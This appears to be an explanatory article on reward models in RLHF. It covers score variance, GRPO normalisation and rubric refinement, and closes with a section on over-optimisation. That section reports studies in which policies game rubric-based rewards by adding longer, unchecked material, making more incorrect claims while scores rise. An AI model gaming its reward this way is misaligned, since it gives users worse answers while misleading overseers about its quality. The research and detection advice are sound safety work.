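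Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Usually, one rater's scores served as the reward and the other raters' average was the target. In another test, GPT-4o scored the summaries. They estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs, forecast the gain for the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average error at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

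| Forecast based on | Summaries | Summaries, GPT-4o scores | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| A only | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Reliability only | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |
| *Average actual gain* | *0.215* | *0.068* | *0.852* | *0.333* |

The reliability forecast uses only the spread of the human ratings and of the scores, not the correlation between them. It did worse than the other two forecasts in every column, and for GPT-4o its error was more than twice the gain. So consistent ratings are not enough to show that a reward model will help. The exact formula matters less, since fitting a rising curve to the same ratings worked about as well.

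The team checked the forecasts only for very gentle selection, up to d = 0.10. Picking the better-scoring of two outputs usually gives a d of 0.17 to 0.19. The main tests also pooled all prompts, so some of the gain could come from favouring easy prompts over hard ones. When the team trained a small language model with DPO, the gain was 0.021 as measured by another reward model, not by people. That was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly smaller than the error from predicting no gain.

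The team simulated picking the highest-scoring of several outputs in 2,101 cases, and only four stayed within d = 0.10. All four used expert ratings of summaries in which 85% to 89% of the outputs shared the top score, so there was hardly anything to select between.

### What equal scores do to training

The same limit applies to a policy. Suppose a reward model gives the same top score to the best share s of the policy's outputs and correctly scores the rest lower. Training that reweights existing outputs can at most remove everything below the top score. The remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities, so the new policy beats the old one with probability 1 − s/2, and the KL divergence can't exceed −log s.

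| Outputs sharing the top score | Highest possible win rate | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2.30 |
| 30% | 85% | 1.20 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.11 |

Policy-gradient methods, which RLHF commonly uses, make an output more probable if its score is above the average for its prompt and less probable if it is below. If every sampled output has the same score, none is above or below the average, so the scores for that prompt don't change the policy.

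Nearly equal scores can slow training even if they are in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/∛V, where V is the reward variance. This variance is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's outputs and their mean. If it is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This matters for a reward model trained with squared error on capped ratings because its scores bunch near the cap.

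To test the theory, the researchers kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed its scores together. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy by their standard but a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models on the same scale. Policies improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, improvement correlated with variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own outputs at −0.28, and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the artificial one, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner. In another experiment, training with a public reward model that had high variance but low accuracy raised that model's scores the most but didn't produce the best policy.

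A developer might try to solve the problem by stretching the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, does this automatically. It samples several outputs for each prompt and replaces each score r with

(r − mean)/(standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Four outputs with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.99 become almost exactly the same numbers, so the policy gets an equally strong push from a difference 100 times smaller.

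Rescaling helps if the small difference is real, but it can also magnify noise. Suppose the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 1, about 99% of the variance in the scores is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, 20% of the variance is real, but rescaling makes the updates as large as in the first case. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

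One precaution is to skip groups whose scores vary less than the reward model's known error. Another is to subtract the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, so that groups with similar scores have less influence. Neither adds information about which output is better, so the more lasting remedy is a reward model that ranks good outputs more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues tested such a remedy with rubrics, checklists that a language model uses to score outputs. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two responses. On general prompts, policies trained with the original rubrics had a win rate of 31.3% against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with two good responses raised the win rate to 33.5%, using two great responses raised it to 36.8%, and using several comparisons among varied great responses raised it to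 39.7%. On health prompts, the four win rates were 21.7%, 22.4%, 26.5% and 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the gains might be smaller with human judges.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps raising its reward while its outputs get worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that output quality typically rises and then declines as a policy trains on a learned reward model, and that the same happens with rubrics on tasks unlike those in training.

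*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one way this can happen. In the rubrics it examines, 90.2% of the weight is on things a response should contain. After training, responses met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but met only 49.6% of the criteria for things to avoid, down from 51.6%. Responses also got longer and made more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, but a policy could plausibly earn points by adding material without checking it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge that didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

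A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test set doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. They measured story quality with a larger reference model trained on Reddit votes. One policy's Elo rating from the reference model reached 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. On the usual Elo scale, that means the reference model would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. In another experiment, a judge that matched the reference model on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that matched it on 82.3%.

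All of these judges are models, and a different judge can give a different answer. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. Based on the reference ratings for two pairs of policies, those trained with verdict-only judges should win about 75% of comparisons. When another language model compared the stories, those policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). In one pair, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line, which human readers would soon notice.

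During training, developers can have people compare about 200 outputs from the current policy with outputs from a version a few hundred steps older, without telling them which is which. If the reward is still rising but people prefer the new outputs only about half the time, further training on that reward model is unlikely to help. If they prefer the older outputs, developers should return to the older version and collect new comparisons between the policy's latest outputs, including the ones the reward model scores highest.
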